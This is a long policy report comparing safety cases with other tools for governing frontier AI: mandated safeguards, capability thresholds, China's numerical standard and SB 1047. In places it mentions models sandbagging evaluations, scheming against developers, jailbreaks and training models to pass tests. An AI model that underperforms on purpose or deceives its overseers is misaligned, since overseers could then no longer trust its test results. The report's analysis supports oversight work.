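# Alternatives and complements to safety cases for governing frontier AI

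## What a safety case is, and the questions on which the alternatives differ

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Several US laws define them as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The few companies that build these models know far more about them than any government does, so outsiders need a way to find out whether a new model could help cause a catastrophe, and a rule for what happens if it could. One way is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Lawmakers can also prescribe safeguards, impose duties that depend on a model's level of dangerous capability, require licences, disclosure or audits, hold developers liable for harm, or make them insure against it.

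According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases entered formal use in British nuclear power in 1965. Other dangerous industries, including offshore oil, later adopted them.

### The parts, and a short example

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. Other writers call the objective the top-level claim, and the scope is the stated context of use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, and evidence as an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts. The argument, which is the easiest part to leave out, is the rule for inferring the claim from the evidence.

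A safety case differs from a file of test results in two ways. Its top-level claim must be about an outcome, namely that the risk is low enough, so showing that the developer followed good practice is not enough. The reader also starts by presuming that the system is unsafe.

Suppose a developer says that its new model gives no serious help with cyberattacks. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out what a safety case for such a model might contain. Much shortened, it goes like this:

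1. Top-level claim, with its context: offered to the public through the developer's own interface, with the model's weights kept private, the model does not raise the risk of cyberattack to an unacceptable level.
2. The easiest route to harm is a technically trained person with no security skills who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. If the model cannot lift that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, more demanding attacks are unlikely to be a worry either.
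3. Capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver hunts for a string of characters hidden in a practice system, stand in for the real attack. Trials with people at both skill levels show which score separates them.
4. Evidence: the model scored below the apprentice mark, even after testers gave it tools and worked hard to draw out its best performance.

Each step depends on an assumption that a critic can challenge, and the literature calls a successful challenge a defeater. Commercial pressure might lead testers to pick exercises at which the model does badly. A hostile state might have training data that the testers lack, and use it to get more out of the model than they did. The model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The exercises don't cover new kinds of attack, and for those Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking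 the model offline. That plan fails if the developer has published the weights, since anyone can keep a copy.

Buhl and colleagues illustrate the objective with a numerical risk limit, a chance below 10^-7 (one in ten million) per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Goemans and colleagues decline to use a number because nobody can yet reliably derive a probability from test scores. That seems the more honest choice for now, though it leaves the reviewer to interpret "unacceptable".

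### The proposal for frontier AI

Buhl and colleagues propose that one team within a company would write the safety case, a separate team would review it, and senior management would use it to decide whether to train or release a model. The company would keep the document up to date and could show it to customers and governments. Most large developers already publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk across all its models. A safety case covers one system and demands more of the developer, who has to show that the model stayed below the framework's danger levels and also explain why a model below those levels is safe.

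A safety case could have four legal uses. Developers could file it for information with a regulator that has no power to block the release. A regulator could use it to check whether a developer had met a general duty to manage risk. Its approval could be a condition of a licence, as in nuclear power. Or a court could use it after an accident to decide whether the developer had been negligent. Safety cases are therefore only partly an alternative to the other mechanisms, several of which could use one as an input.

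Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases most closely with a set of specific rules. Rules are public, simple to check and easier to enforce evenly, but they go out of date and require the regulator to know what works. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases suit frontier AI because the technology moves fast and the few companies involved hold most of the expertise and can bear the cost. They would still add fixed rules for well-understood risks, and turn good practice into rules as the frontier advances. They admit that their evidence from older industries is thin, since practitioners mostly believe that safety cases work but few studies measure whether they do.

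Two leading developers have taken up parts of the idea. Google DeepMind (2025) described a safety case as an assessable argument that severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level, with general release only if a corporate governance body approves it. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google writes a safety case when a model reaches a "critical capability level", an ability that could lead to severe harm if nothing were done about it. If a model is below all the listed levels, Google considers its risk acceptable without a safety case. Google's policy would therefore not require the case in the cyber example above, which argues that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

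Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not use the term "safety case". It recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" for safety at each of several danger levels, and that third parties ideally decide which arguments are adequate. Anthropic's own commitments are narrower. It publishes Risk Reports on its models and aims to have outsiders review them.

### Why the argument is hard, and what the critics say

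An aircraft control system has a specification, and engineers freeze its software after certification, but a general-purpose model has no full specification. Developers discover its abilities after training, as Lee and colleagues point out, and those abilities shift with prompts, tools and further training. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not learn that the model has changed. Millions of people can use a model for any purpose, so no one can list all its uses. A developer can test for every danger it thought of and still not know how many it missed. Goemans and colleagues call this doubt about completeness perhaps the core challenge.

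Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think that AI developers and researchers have borrowed the method carelessly. In safety engineering, work on a safety case starts with the first design decisions and continues until the system goes out of service. AI developers and researchers mostly start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found no problems. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout development, and that test flights only confirm this.

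They also find the analysis of hazards weak. Some writers on AI count only harms involving thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which leaves it unclear whether a known fault, such as a model that pursues the wrong goal, counts as a hazard before it causes harm on that scale. They also point out a formal error in Goemans and colleagues' work, which rests the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They fear "paper safety", in which a document is used to rubber-stamp a decision already made. They add that if developers borrow only the name, the record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation does not support their use in AI.

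The complaint about timing is largely fair to the cyber template but less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who say that a developer should start the case during design and maintain it after release. The problem is also harder to fix than to identify. Safety engineers try first to eliminate a hazard, but an AI developer often cannot, because a model that can find flaws for a programmer who wants to fix them can also find them for an attacker. Feakins and colleagues concede that many of their field's quantitative methods may not carry over to AI, and that frontier AI lacks the industry standards from which other engineers derive their safety requirements.

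One published case has had a thorough outside review. Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six people spent about four person-months in total reviewing the case (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). The top-level claim did not define "severe harm" or specify whether the "internal deployment" it covered meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has some 185,000 employees.

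A central premise was that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do such damage. The reviewers countered with the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any stealth. The test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

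Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they judged a document that may have been a research exercise by the standard for a release decision. More contact with Google DeepMind might have closed some of the gaps. Still, they could find the doubtful premise because the company had written it down, and getting developers to write down their premises is a large part of the purpose of a safety case.

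### Five questions for comparing the mechanisms

Mechanisms differ in what they specify and in who bears the burden of proof. A rule can specify the means (use this safeguard), the outcome (keep the risk below this level), the procedure (run these tests, hold this review) or only the information that a developer must hand over. Under a safety case regime, the developer bears the burden of proof and may not release a system without meeting it, whereas in a lawsuit the burden usually falls on the injured person.

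It also matters who judges. A safety case reviewed by the developer's own governance body gives outsiders very different grounds for trust than one reviewed by a public regulator, even if the two documents are identical. Mechanisms also differ in whether they act before any harm or only after it.

The last question is what happens on failure, and developers can change their answers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting deployment among the usual parts of developers' policies. In its first policy, Anthropic pledged to pause if safeguards fell behind, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now says it cannot commit to carrying out its industry-wide recommendations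 by itself.

In their usual forms, which particular laws vary and combine, the mechanisms answer the five questions as follows.

| Mechanism | What is fixed | Who carries the burden of proof | Who judges | Before or after harm | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Outcome: risk is low enough | Developer | Company body, outside reviewer or regulator | Before, with updates | No release, or a narrower one, until the case holds |
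| Mandated safeguards | Means | Regulator justifies the rule; developer shows that it complied | Regulator | Before | Order to comply, or a fine |
| Capability thresholds | Procedure: test, then act on the result | Developer, mainly once a model reaches the threshold | Usually the developer | Before | Extra safeguards, delay or a halt |
| Licensing | Whatever conditions the authority sets | Applicant | Public authority | Before | No permission, or loss of it |
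| Filed disclosure | Information | Developer must report, but need not prove safety | Nobody has to approve; officials and the public can read | Mostly before; incident reports after | Penalty for a missing or false report; the release goes ahead |
| Compliance audit | Procedure: the law and the developer's own framework | Developer shows its records | Outside auditor | Before, at intervals | Adverse finding, which a regulator may act on |
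| Adequacy assessment | Outcome | Developer | Outside assessor | Before | Adverse opinion, binding only if a law or contract says so |
| Management-system certification | Procedure | Organisation seeking the certificate | Certification body | Before, with renewals | No certificate |
| Liability | Outcome, or a standard of care | Usually the injured party | Court | After, though the prospect can deter | Damages |
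| Insurance | Terms of the policy | Developer seeking cover | Insurer | Price and conditions before; payment after | Higher price, exclusions or no cover |

### An invented release

This report applies every mechanism to the same invented example. A company has trained a model with 4×10^26 operations, four times the figure in those US laws. Its revenue was $2 billion last year and $3 billion over the past 36 months, during which it spent $6 billion on AI development. These financial figures matter because some laws apply only to developers above a certain size. The company's tests suggest that the model can find and exploit software flaws at expert level. The company now wants to release the model to the public.

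For this model, the safety case sketched earlier fails at its fourth step because the scores are above the threshold. The company would have to argue instead that its safeguards stop attackers from using the skill, or that the model reliably refuses to help them. Buhl and colleagues expected developers to reach this point and warned that the methods for supporting these arguments were much less developed than capability tests.

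Even the trigger can be disputed. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a technical report from an association of developers, every member firm has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Forum acknowledges that thresholds can be hard to set and test. Google sets its cyber threshold at the point where a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". An expert-level score on a set of exercises is a reason to suspect that the invented model has reached that threshold, but somebody still has to judge whether it has.

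## Mandated minimum safeguards

A government can list precautions that all developers must take, instead of asking them to argue that their models are safe. A prescriptive requirement specifies the safeguard a developer must use but does not establish whether the result is safe enough. Few laws consist only of such requirements. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places legal duties on a range from principles to rules. In its example, a speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle that the driver has to interpret.

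### One duty written both ways

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, at a fraction of what the training cost. Written as a principle, the duty to guard them might read: "A developer shall protect its model weights adequately, given the harm that a thief could do with them." Written as a rule, it might read:

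1. The developer keeps the weights encrypted, on servers it has listed for the regulator.
2. Two named employees must approve every copy.
3. Network equipment limits how much data can leave those servers in a day.
4. The developer logs all access and keeps the logs for two years.
5. Once a year an outside team tries to steal the weights, and the developer fixes any weakness within 60 days.

An inspector with the logs and server settings could check most of this list quickly, and the developer would know beforehand whether it would pass. But a company could comply with all five points and still have its weights stolen, for example if two approved employees took bribes. The principle covers that case too, but the developer and the regulator can argue for months over what "adequately" means, and the developer, who pays for the security, is the first to judge whether it is adequate.

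Policymakers decide what a rule requires when they draft it, but they leave each company to work out what a principle requires when deciding how to comply. Schuett and colleagues warn of three problems beyond the trade-offs that Buhl and colleagues describe: companies can game rules, while principles leave companies less certain of what the law requires and can make it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

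### When a rule is worth writing

Schuett and colleagues decide how specific a duty should be by asking how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear what conduct would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far the companies' interests match the public's. In their view, whether legislators, regulators or standards bodies should fill in the details depends mainly on who has the expertise and who can update the text quickly.

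They applied these questions to nine practices from a 2023 UK government paper, and the answers varied widely. Rules on what developers must report can already be quite specific, because regulators know roughly what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it. Requirements for securing model weights should be more specific than broad principles but less specific than detailed rules. Duties to test for dangerous abilities and to prevent misuse should stay abstract for now, since the methods are new and changing fast. They recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and adding rules over time.

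By Schuett and colleagues' criteria, poor understanding of frontier AI's risks favours principles, while the gap between private and public interests favours rules. They rely on supervision to close that gap, so they have to assume that a regulator with limited expertise can judge a company's practices more easily than it can write rules for them. That may be right, but judging also takes considerable work. The review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case took four person-months.

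The economic case for rules comes from Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), where "standard" means roughly what Schuett and colleagues call a principle. A rule typically costs more to write, because somebody has to work out the right conduct in advance. A standard costs more to use, because each company and later each court has to work that out for itself. Rules therefore save money when the same situation recurs often. If a rule costs F more to write than a standard and saves s each time someone applies it, the rule is cheaper once n × s exceeds F, where n is the number of applications before the rule needs rewriting.

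If a detailed testing rule costs $5 million more to draft than a one-line duty but saves $100,000 in legal advice and disputes at each release, it breaks even after 50 releases. Five developers that each release four frontier models a year would reach that point in two and a half years, when the rule might already be out of date. A company that rents out computing power faces the same question about every large customer, so a detailed rule on identity checks could pay off sooner, even if it saved much less per check.

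Kaplow adds that people are more likely to behave as a law intends if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. This matters more when the harm could be catastrophic, because a court that defines "adequate" only after a disaster cannot prevent it.

### Five candidate safeguards

Of the safeguards that could be mandated, security for model weights is the closest to a workable rulebook. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attacker a developer should be able to withstand, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A law could set the level required for each kind of model and list the controls for each level. US guidelines for microbiology laboratories similarly list containment measures for each biosafety level, down to the position of the handwashing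 sinks.

An inspector can check a developer's settings and logs, and can hire a team to attempt a theft. The security levels would go out of date slowly, but the lists of controls would do so faster as attackers find new methods. Schuett and colleagues observe that experts have drafted fairly detailed guidance even though AI security is a young field. They think this is because national security specialists could reuse what they already knew, some of it classified.

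Named pre-release tests would probably go out of date fastest, because a fixed set loses its value once every new model passes it or the answers leak into training data. If a regulator required a set of capture-the-flag exercises, for example, an inspector could confirm that the developer ran them on the right version of the model, and could rerun them. It would be much harder to check whether the developer tried hard enough to bring out the model's best performance. The techniques that work differ between models, the developer's staff know them best, and a low score doesn't show how thorough the attempt was.

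The most detailed draft rules for customer checks are in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly described the checks with the banking term "know your customer". They would have applied to operators of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would need about 46 days to train the invented model, which takes 4×10^26 operations. When a customer bought enough computing power to train such a model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and keep records for seven years.

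An inspector can easily confirm that those records exist, but not that the customer told the truth, since a front company can supply a real name and a valid card. The procedure would stay useful for longer than the size threshold, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. A developer could also check its own users, and offer the hypothetical model's ability to find software flaws only to security firms it has identified.

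Misuse filters are programs that screen users' prompts and the model's answers. An inspector can test them by sending a sample of forbidden and harmless requests and counting the mistakes. A rule that named a specific filtering technique would become outdated when the technique did, so Schuett and colleagues propose that standards bodies instead set a target, such as a level of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A target stays useful for longer, provided someone keeps adding new jailbreaks to the test.

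A shutdown capability is the simplest safeguard to check, because an inspector can order a drill and time it, and the rule should rarely need updating. SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to promptly stop training a model and running every copy under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to weigh the risk that a sudden stop would disrupt critical infrastructure. The requirement would not have covered copies made from published or stolen weights, which are outside the developer's control, so a shutdown rule is of little use without a rule on weight security.

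### China's numerical standard

China has gone furthest in quantifying such duties. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports officials who handle the filing and registration of such services. A compliance guide from Tech Jack Solutions lists the standard as recommended rather than mandatory.

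The standard sets out 31 types of risk, among them incitement to subvert state power, eight named kinds of discrimination, and breaches of privacy. At least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31. This figure stands in the main text and applies to the model's raw output, before any further processing. The other figures for testing models come from an appendix of reference methods:

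| Test | Size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 questions, covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test is sensible because, without it, a developer could pass the others with a model that refused almost everything. Providers also have to screen user input, suspend people who repeatedly enter illegal material, and reject any source of training data in which such material exceeds 5 percent.

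These figures are far too loose for catastrophic risk. Suppose that each attempt to get a forbidden answer had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the highest failure rate that the refusal test allows. Someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why a pass mark for offensive content is too low for requests where one success could do great damage. The standard also does not test a model's capabilities. The hypothetical model could pass unless assessors counted working attack code as "endangering national security".

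Developers can also train a model to pass the tests. As one training measure, the Chinese standard suggests building a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model, and testing again. If that bank overlaps with the one used for the assessment, a model can pass because it was trained on some of the same questions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published the English translation, doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

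### SB 1047 and rules that developers write themselves

SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Most of its central duties were principles, despite its reputation as a strict mandate. Before training, a developer had to adopt "reasonable" protections against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. The developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or comparable harm. The California Legislature kept hard rules mostly for requirements that are easy to check, such as the shutdown capability, yearly outside audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

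The bill would have required each developer to write and adopt its own safety and security protocol, with requirements stated objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. Developers would also have had to record their tests so that others could repeat them. The protocol would have given auditors definite requirements to check without requiring legislators to know which safeguards work. However, a company could have written itself an easy protocol. The bill partly addressed this by letting courts that were deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care compare its protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

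The fines would have been modest for companies of this size. If the computing for the hypothetical model cost $300 million, the maximum fine would have been $30 million for a first violation and $90 million for a later one. These fines would have applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The state's attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the bill mainly added transparency to existing law. That fits the bill's text, since the public would have seen redacted protocols and audit reports even if no one paid a fine.

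### Objections to a fixed list

Critics point out that fixed rules become outdated. For several years, developers trained models to refuse harmful requests mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to guide training. By 2024, as Schuett and colleagues report, research suggested that intervening on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A law that prescribed the older method would have required companies to keep using it. Rules are also slow to draft. The Chinese standard grew out of a technical document of February 2024 and took effect 21 months later.

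Detailed US requirements for nuclear power plants did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and many people found them too burdensome. From the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards principles-based regulation. AI regulators may be in a worse position to write detailed rules than nuclear regulators were, because nuclear regulators at first knew more than the industry did.

Drafters can reduce the risk of safeguards going out of date by requiring a routine without fixing its contents. For example, the appendix to the Chinese standard provides for weekly updates to the list of banned keywords and monthly updates to the test questions. Going out of date is also much less of a concern for access logs and shutdown drills than for named tests.

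A second worry is that companies may do no more than the minimum. A company that has met every listed requirement can cite its compliance as a defence and has little reason to spend more. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars met emissions limits only when their software detected a test. The usual remedy is to add a general duty to the specific requirements, as SB 1047 did by requiring "other appropriate measures" beyond the named ones.

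The effect of a mandated minimum also depends on what companies already do. According to *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page from the bill's supporters, many leading developers were already doing similar tests. If so, a minimum would have changed little at those companies at first. It would have constrained newcomers and any leading developer that later wanted to back away from its commitments, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its pledge to pause.

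The most serious objection to mandating minimum safeguards is that nobody yet knows which ones work. This objection is persuasive for capability tests and misuse filters, where legal approval could create false confidence. It is weaker for weight security and shutdown, where other industries have long experience and it is clear how failures could lead to harm. A minimum requirement is justified if the reduction in risk outweighs the burden it imposes, even if it does not make a model safe.

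Fixed rules are also hard to argue around, which matters when a company wants to release a model before its competitors do. In a safety case, a skilled writer can argue that a missing control does not matter, and a reviewer has to find the flaw in the argument. If a rule requires a working shutdown procedure, a developer without one has broken the rule, however well it justifies the omission.

### A rulebook beneath a safety case

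A regulator could combine minimum safeguards with safety cases by checking the short list of required safeguards first and turning to the safety case only if the developer passed. The results of the check would serve as evidence in the safety case. For example, the cyber template assumes that the weights stay private and that the developer can take the model offline. An inspector's report on weight security and a timed shutdown drill would support both assumptions better than the developer's word.

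Lawmakers could also specify some of what a safety case must contain, much as the FRONTIER Act includes a power to set minimum contents for developers' frameworks. To avoid blocking better methods, they could let a developer replace a required safeguard if its safety case showed that the substitute protected at least as well. I would limit that exception to filters and tests, because extending it to shutdown and weight security would reopen disputes that a mandatory minimum is meant to settle.

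Meeting the minimum safeguards should not count as proof of safety. In the EU, authorities presume that a company has complied with the law if it follows certain official technical standards, which is called a "presumption of conformity". If a regulator attached such a presumption to the minimum safeguards, companies would have little reason to write a serious safety case.

Suppose the developer of the invented model guards the weights to the required level, has run the named tests, identifies its business customers, filters requests and can shut the model down within an hour. The developer has then met the minimum requirements, and the regulator can confirm that without settling any difficult question about AI. The developer still has to address in the safety case whether the filters and customer checks are enough to stop attackers from using the model's hacking skill.

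## Capability thresholds and the duties they trigger

A capability threshold ties a developer's duties to what its model can do, whereas a mandatory list of safeguards applies to every frontier model, however weak or dangerous. Once a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, its developer has to add specified safeguards or stop until they are ready. Developers can put off expensive precautions until a model's abilities require them, and in principle everyone else knows beforehand what will happen at each level.

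Most published thresholds go back to a promise that sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They agreed to name the levels at which severe risks would become intolerable, to explain how they would keep their models below those levels, and not to develop or release any model they could not keep below them. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025 (Stelling, Murray et al., *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

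### From a dangerous ability to a duty

To set a capability threshold, a developer first has to define the capability. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, one threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Nobody can safely test that directly, so the developer picks tests that indicate the ability, such as exam questions, laboratory planning tasks, or trials in which novices work with and without the model. In practice, a score on these tests becomes the threshold.

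Models improve between tests, so the developer also needs a safety margin and a testing schedule. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set the margin at six times the model's "effective compute", or training computation adjusted for better algorithms. A model was far enough from the dangerous level only if a successor with six times its effective compute would still fall short of that level.

Whether a sixfold margin is enough depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year and the developer tests every t years, the margin must be larger than g^t. Anthropic uses ninefold yearly growth as an illustration. At that rate, effective compute triples in six months, so testing every six months keeps growth between tests well inside the margin. If progress were twice as fast, at 81-fold a year, effective compute would grow ninefold in six months, and a model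 could exceed the margin before the next test.

Anthropic (2026) admits in its policy's change log that its methods could not predict the margin with confidence, that it finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. In October 2024 it dropped the figure of six for the margin and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It also stopped naming the tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them. Instead, its staff had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold.

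When a model reaches the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards it named or holds the model back. Companies leave themselves a lot of discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as important as a pause, and that it is often unclear who has the final say.

### Computing power, ability and risk

Laws tend to set their first threshold in computing power. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, unless the developer shows otherwise. Several US laws start at 10^26. Before training begins, a developer knows how much computing power the run will use, and an inspector can check that amount against the hardware and the time it ran.

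However, the figure counts only the operations used to train a model, and developers need fewer and fewer of them to reach the same ability. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with 10^25 operations in a little over two years, and soon afterwards with fewer than even the EU's threshold. The count also misses gains from better tools, from letting a model reason for longer, and from training a small model on a large one's answers.

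A capability test measures danger more directly, but a low score may only mean that the testers stopped too early or that the model deliberately underperformed. Danger also depends on who has access to the model. A model that can write attack code is less dangerous when only 50 vetted security firms can use it than when anyone can download it for free, but it gets the same score either way.

A risk threshold, such as the one-in-ten-million limit that Buhl and colleagues use as an illustration, also accounts for users and safeguards, but nobody can yet measure that risk. Every company in Stelling and colleagues' study scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Several companies judge their risk relative to their competitors', so one company can use another's lapse to justify its own.

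Regulators could use computing power to decide who has to test, then the test results to decide who has to add safeguards, and then a judgment of risk to decide whether those safeguards are enough.

### The argument on each side of the line

A safety case can support that last judgment. Below a threshold, the developer can argue briefly that the model lacks the capability, as in the cyber template, but above it must argue that the safeguards are good enough.

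Anthropic describes this shift in its entry on misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. As long as serious sabotage by such a system is only plausible, the case may be "relatively simple" and rest mainly on the model's limits. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably have to add monitoring, restrictions on what models can access inside the company, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive.

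Capability thresholds are hardest to apply to models just below them. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a level it called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If the model had reached that level, the company would have had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. Anthropic said that ruling the level out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. A clear improvement over an earlier model is a better trigger than the level itself, because the developer has to start work before anyone settles whether the new model has reached the level.

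The big developers differ in how they require a safety argument. Google writes a safety case only when a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" capability level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI's staff set out the evidence in a Safeguards Report, an internal advisory group reviews it, and the company's leaders decide.

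Anthropic has four capability thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It recommends that the whole industry provide a "strong argument" at each threshold, but does not promise to do so itself.

In practice, Anthropic comes close to writing a safety case. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks the argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and a later one is that the company has analysed the threats well enough.

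### Commitments that companies have weakened

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic has since weakened this commitment and now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and Anthropic's own measures fall short of theirs. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones determine the pace of development.

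Companies had already weakened smaller commitments. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. Two months later it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

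Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company could always revise its policy and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A commenter replied that the old text read as unconditional and was very clear about when Anthropic would pause.

The commenter seems right about how the main commitment read. GovAI would still rather a company be honest about its constraints than make promises it will not keep, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse. Anthropic's reason is serious, but it applies to every voluntary threshold. A company under competitive pressure can rewrite such a threshold just as it starts to constrain the company.

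### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They give reasons, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A hypothetical company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54 percent, the study's "peer ceiling".

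| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed, so their thresholds can only cover dangers someone thought of beforehand. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. These governance gaps are the least excusable, since other industries solved the same problems long ago and AI companies could copy their solutions without new science.

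The totals deserve less weight. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a firm that promises little but does a lot scores poorly. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, was also the lead author of the scheme that supplied its criteria. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite.

### Chinese developers

Chinese companies have mostly promised to test their models without saying what results would stop them from going ahead. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that 17 companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed commitments in December 2024 to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. A July 2025 update also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication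 and cyberattack skills but has not published the results.

The closest Chinese counterpart to a threshold policy is a July 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and it sets two kinds of threshold. A model that approaches a "yellow line", which serves as a safety margin, gets stronger protections and more oversight before work proceeds. One that crosses a "red line" can face limits on further development or release. The two organizations offer the framework as a template for other developers to adopt.

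Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require threshold policies and tests for catastrophic risk. They argue that these would fit the prevention and monitoring phases of the country's existing emergency system, which already covers earthquakes and epidemics. They also point to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, under which developers define at least one risk tier that no current model has reached and estimate when their models will reach it. These estimates could give officials time to prepare.

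### A threshold met by expectation

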